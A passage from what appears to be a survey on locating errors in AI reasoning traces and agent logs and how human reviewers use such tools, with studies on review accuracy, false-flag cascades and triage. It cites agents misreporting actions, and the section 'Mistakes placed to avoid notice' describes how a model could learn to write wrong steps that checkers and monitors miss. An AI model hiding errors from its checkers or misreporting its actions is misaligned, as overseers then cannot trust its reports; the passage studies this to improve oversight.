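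Poor suggestions limit how much labelling work is saved. In Fan and colleagues' study, the final labels matched the three models' suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators had many to correct.

Proposals may save more time in review, which took about 80 of the 115 minutes per run in TRAIL, over four rounds. A reviewer who already has the first annotator's label mainly needs to know whether an earlier step is wrong, and a list of suspect steps before the labelled one shows where to look.

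Localization can also be used to choose which traces people read. Suppose two automatic methods give the same error position in 40% of traces, the share that remained after the consensus filter. If people accept those labels and read only the other traces, judging the steps in order, the average falls from 100 judgments per trace to 60. Checking 5% of the accepted traces adds 2 more, so the saving is 38%. The saving in time would probably be smaller, because the traces left for people are likely to be longer and harder. The two methods may also give the same incorrect position, so the check has to cover enough accepted traces to estimate how often that happens.

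When the method's output becomes the final label, people only have to check a sample. Reading 100 traces of this length takes about 10,000 judgments, or one for every ten traces in a collection of 100,000. People can use the sample to estimate the collection's error rate, but not to confirm every label. That may be good enough for training a reward model, although human labels gave better results in the comparison above. A test set needs labels that are more reliable than the methods it evaluates. Even Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, whose method learns from failed runs without step labels, needed labelled runs to choose its settings and measure its accuracy.

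## Oversight: what a located error tells a human reviewer

A tool that locates errors should help a reviewer decide whether to accept a model's result, or find out why a run failed, but only if five premises hold:

- The trace reflects how the model reached its answer.
- Somebody notices the failure.
- The tool points at or near the step where the mistake began.
- A reviewer who looks at that step recognizes the mistake.
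- Correcting the mistake improves the result.

The accuracy benchmarks test only whether the tool points to the first wrong step. There is less evidence about the human reviewers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### What the trace leaves out

Many reviewers can't read the trace itself. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven providers of reasoning models disclosed in March 2026. OpenAI and Google supplied only summaries of the reasoning, both in their apps and to developers. Anthropic and xAI showed app users a summary, but Anthropic gave developers the raw reasoning while xAI gave them nothing. Only DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed everyone the raw reasoning. A summary of the pens trace might read "worked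 out the cost of the pens", which leaves out the $3 price.

Agent logs can have similar gaps, because some record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in failure attribution from using full traces.

Even a complete trace may omit what led to the answer. In the experiments with hidden hints described earlier, models followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. Readers also misjudge which steps matter. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

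How useful a located error is depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A reviewer checking a proof can reject it at the first unsound step, regardless of how the model produced the text. But to investigate why an agent recommended one supplier over another, a reviewer needs the real reason, which the trace may not show, so a trace without a wrong step is weak evidence that the reason was good.

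### Failures that nobody notices

Comparing runs, measuring prefix success rates and delta debugging all start from a failure that an oracle has detected, so nobody searches for a wrong step if the oracle accepts the answer. Yet the ProcessBench labels showed that solutions to hard problems often contain wrong steps even when the final answer is correct. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of coding agents by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of the runs that passed their tests had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing verification. These runs don't necessarily contain a false step, but a test of the final code can't distinguish them from careful work.

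People acting as the oracle can also miss wrong results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result, although the participants could inspect the steps and intervene. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

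Scientists who know the subject miss errors too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports who caught which errors in three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by agents other than the team's lead agent. The person often caught problems that required scientific judgment or inspecting the outputs, especially plots.

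Step-by-step checks and language-model judges don't need a known failure, so reviewers can also run them on accepted results. But accepted results contain fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the alarms will be false.

### One false flag and 18 flagged steps

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool for reviewing long traces. It splits a trace into sentences, then uses GPT-5 to select those that make a checkable claim and identify the earlier sentences each one relies on. The tool checks factual claims through a web search and translates inferences into formulas for the solver Z3. It then displays a diagram with suspect sentences in red and arcs to the later sentences they may have affected.

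On 13 traces from DeltaBench, ReasonDiag found an average of 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a person can dismiss them, whereas a missed error leaves the person searching the whole trace.

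However, one false alarm can cause others. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6. But the web search returned a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and the checker treated it as a refutation. The tool then flagged 18 steps in a row because of that verdict. Across all traces, 44% of the false flags resulted from an earlier one in this way.

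These 18 flags are no stronger evidence than the single verdict they depend on. A reviewer can dismiss them all at once by following the arcs back to the sentence about triangular numbers, but without doing so may see a long red stretch and reasonably conclude that this part of the reasoning is hopeless. A list of suspects should therefore separate the steps the tool judged wrong from those it flagged only because they depend on another step.

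### Programmers with a ranked list

Measures such as wasted effort rely on perfect bug understanding, the assumption that a programmer who looks at the faulty statement will recognize the fault. Parnin and Orso tested this assumption in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) with 34 graduate students and two debugging tasks. In a Tetris game, square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. In NanoXML, a library that reads XML files, a valid closing tag caused an error. Students had 30 minutes per task, and some received a list of statements ranked by Tarantula.

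In the main experiment, with 24 students, the list made no significant difference to the average time on either task. Among the ten students who finished both tasks, those with the list fixed Tetris in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, and those without it took 14 minutes 28 seconds. The list gave this group no advantage on NanoXML, the harder task. Parnin and Orso conclude that the list helps experienced programmers with simpler code, but the evidence is limited because they selected this group after the experiment, based on who had finished.

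Students skipped around the ranked list of statements instead of reading it in order. They jumped more than one place in 37% of their moves and changed direction ten times on average. Many searched for statements that fitted their own theory of the bug, which may be why the fault's rank had so little effect. In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the NanoXML fault from 83rd place to 16th didn't make them faster.

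The assumption of perfect bug understanding, that programmers recognize a bug when they see the faulty statement, also failed. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement in the list, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

Later studies reached different conclusions. Xie and colleagues gave third-year students 17 tasks with planted bugs in programs of 17 to 500 lines, and concluded that an Ochiai ranking could weaken programmers' ability to find faults. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, object that such small programs may not need a localization tool. They recruited 36 professionals to work on 16 real bugs from four larger Java projects. Participants took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a bug when the fault was among the first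 five entries in their list, 16 minutes when it was sixth to tenth, and 26 minutes when they had no list.

Much of the disagreement may come from the quality of the lists. Xia and colleagues simulated their tools, so the fault was always in the top ten. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, Ochiai ranked only 44% of real faults that high. The professionals also received no description of the bug, only passing and failing tests, which probably made a list more valuable. The studies suggest that a short, reliable list saves time but a long one doesn't. But a high rank isn't always enough, since most students got no measurable help from a list that ranked the Tetris fault seventh.

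An explanation may matter as much as the rank. Parnin and Orso's students asked for variable values and the reasons a statement was on the list. In their survey of earlier work, Parnin and Orso describe Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer click on something in a program's display, ask why it looks that way and follow the answer back through the code. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs, those who used Whyline finished twice as fast as those who used an ordinary debugger.

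### People checking reasoning steps

Reasoning steps can be just as hard to judge in isolation. A reviewer sent to "a pack costs $3" in the pens trace has to check it against the problem. If the tool points one step too late, the reviewer sees correct arithmetic, six packs at $3 for a total of $18, and may approve the trace.

Two controlled studies measured how well people find a wrong step when no tool points to it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to check, all to grade-school problems. The students identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% of the time with a graph of how the values depend on one another. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have been right about 90% of the time.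 The students' verdicts were right only 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the graph, so they must have accepted many wrong solutions.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found the opposite for other kinds of structure. Their 50 participants located 95.5% of planted errors in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Participants also raised more false alarms with the planned format (19.2% compared with 7.7%), yet more of them preferred it. The percentages are imprecise because each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty traces. The graph in the other study may have helped because it showed where each value came from, which a plan doesn't show.

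The first study used traces of four to seven steps, and the second used traces of about four. The failed agent runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) are much longer, averaging 156.3 steps.

ReasonDiag's user study comes closer to this length. Sixteen people used the tool on two traces and rated its help in locating wrong steps at 6.25 out of 7. A mathematics student worked back from the final answer of a 97-step trace to a subtraction where the model wrote that it had to borrow from the thousands but didn't reduce that digit. Another participant said that finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". These results are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues had no comparison group reading plain text, and they report ratings instead of how often participants were right.

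Agent studies that include a comparison group give mixed results. In *AgentStepper* (2026), students and doctoral candidates looked for bugs in the programs that run two coding agents. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with an interactive debugger and 2 of 12 with ordinary logs. For one bug, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't, and the debugger revealed this by showing the actual changes. On questions about what an agent had done, the median scores were almost the same (67% and 64%).

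Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the original interface. They found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, although with 12 participants this could be chance. When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the original (3.6). The new interface showed a green check mark whenever the agent's reasoning contained a claim that a requirement was met, even if the claim was false.

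Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict may keep them from relying too much on the tool. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on cases the AI had judged wrongly. Other kinds of help led people to rely on the AI too much. A localization tool could show the suspect step beside the part of the problem it contradicts and leave the judgment to the reviewer.

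### What a correction changes

Some of Parnin and Orso's students fixed the Tetris failure without correcting the fault. The program stored the wrong number of orientations for the square, and they changed the rotation code to work around it. Nobody who used the ranked list to fix the bug did this. In the pens trace, the equivalent would be to change the final answer to $4 and leave the $3 price. A tool that points to the origin of an error may therefore lead to better repairs even when it saves no time.

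But correcting an early mistake doesn't help if the run failed for another reason. In one Who&When run, step 3 is labeled as the error because a web agent couldn't open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues point out that the agent recovered from this, so they attribute the failure to a later error. Knowing the right step isn't always enough either. When Liang and colleagues restarted failed searches at the suspected step, the result depended heavily on the advice they gave the agent.

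### Mistakes placed to avoid notice

Fault localization was built for accidental faults. A model's mistakes may not be accidental. For example, training that rewards traces a checker accepts could teach the model to write wrong steps that the checker misses.

Fault localization could miss such steps for the reasons described earlier, for example because they occur in every run or introduce a bias a little at a time. If the trace never mentions the real reason for an answer, no dependence link leads to it. A language-model judge may also accept a wrong step that sounds convincing.

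In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, human participants also often accepted wrong results because the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognized 39% of the wrong results when a flowchart summarized the process and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements, although the two groups of tasks weren't equally difficult.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, over 4,551 judgments, elaborate traces led some AI overseers to reject correct work rather than miss errors. But the evidence against a wrong conclusion was always visible in these tasks, so they don't test what happens when a trace hides it. The benchmarks described earlier don't test this either, because their errors either occurred naturally or were planted for a checker to find. Until such tests exist, reviewers shouldn't assume that a trace with no flags is free of mistakes.

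### Triage, audits and recurring errors

A reviewer can still use an unreliable tool to decide which traces to read. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted traces contain a serious mistake, and a tool flags 200 traces, including 60 of those 100. A reviewer who reads the flagged traces can find up to 60 of the mistakes, compared with about 20 from reading 200 traces at random. Locating the exact step matters less here, because the reviewer will read the trace anyway.

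How much human review a system needs depends on more than the model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Reviewers also need to know what to do with the cases they receive. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded tests first regraded every test themselves and found this inefficient.

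Triage leaves 40 mistakes among the 800 unflagged traces in the example. To estimate how many there are, the overseer has to read a random sample of these traces in full, without the tool's suggestions. If 10 of 200 contain a mistake, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. A sample this size can easily miss rare problems. If one trace in 1,000 contains something serious, 200 random traces will include such a case only about 18% of the time.

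Located errors can also reveal recurring problems. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang and colleagues combine the errors found in many traces into a profile of a model's habits and weak points. If many first errors are misread quantities, developers can add a rule that checks every quantity against the problem. This can work even when some locations are wrong, as long as the tool identifies the kind of error correctly.

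The counts will be skewed if the tool finds some kinds of error more easily than others. On LensBench, it missed more than half of the logical errors but few of the safety problems, so a profile based on its output would make logical errors look much rarer than they are. The randomly sampled traces that people read in full can help correct the counts, because they show how often the tool misses each kind of error.
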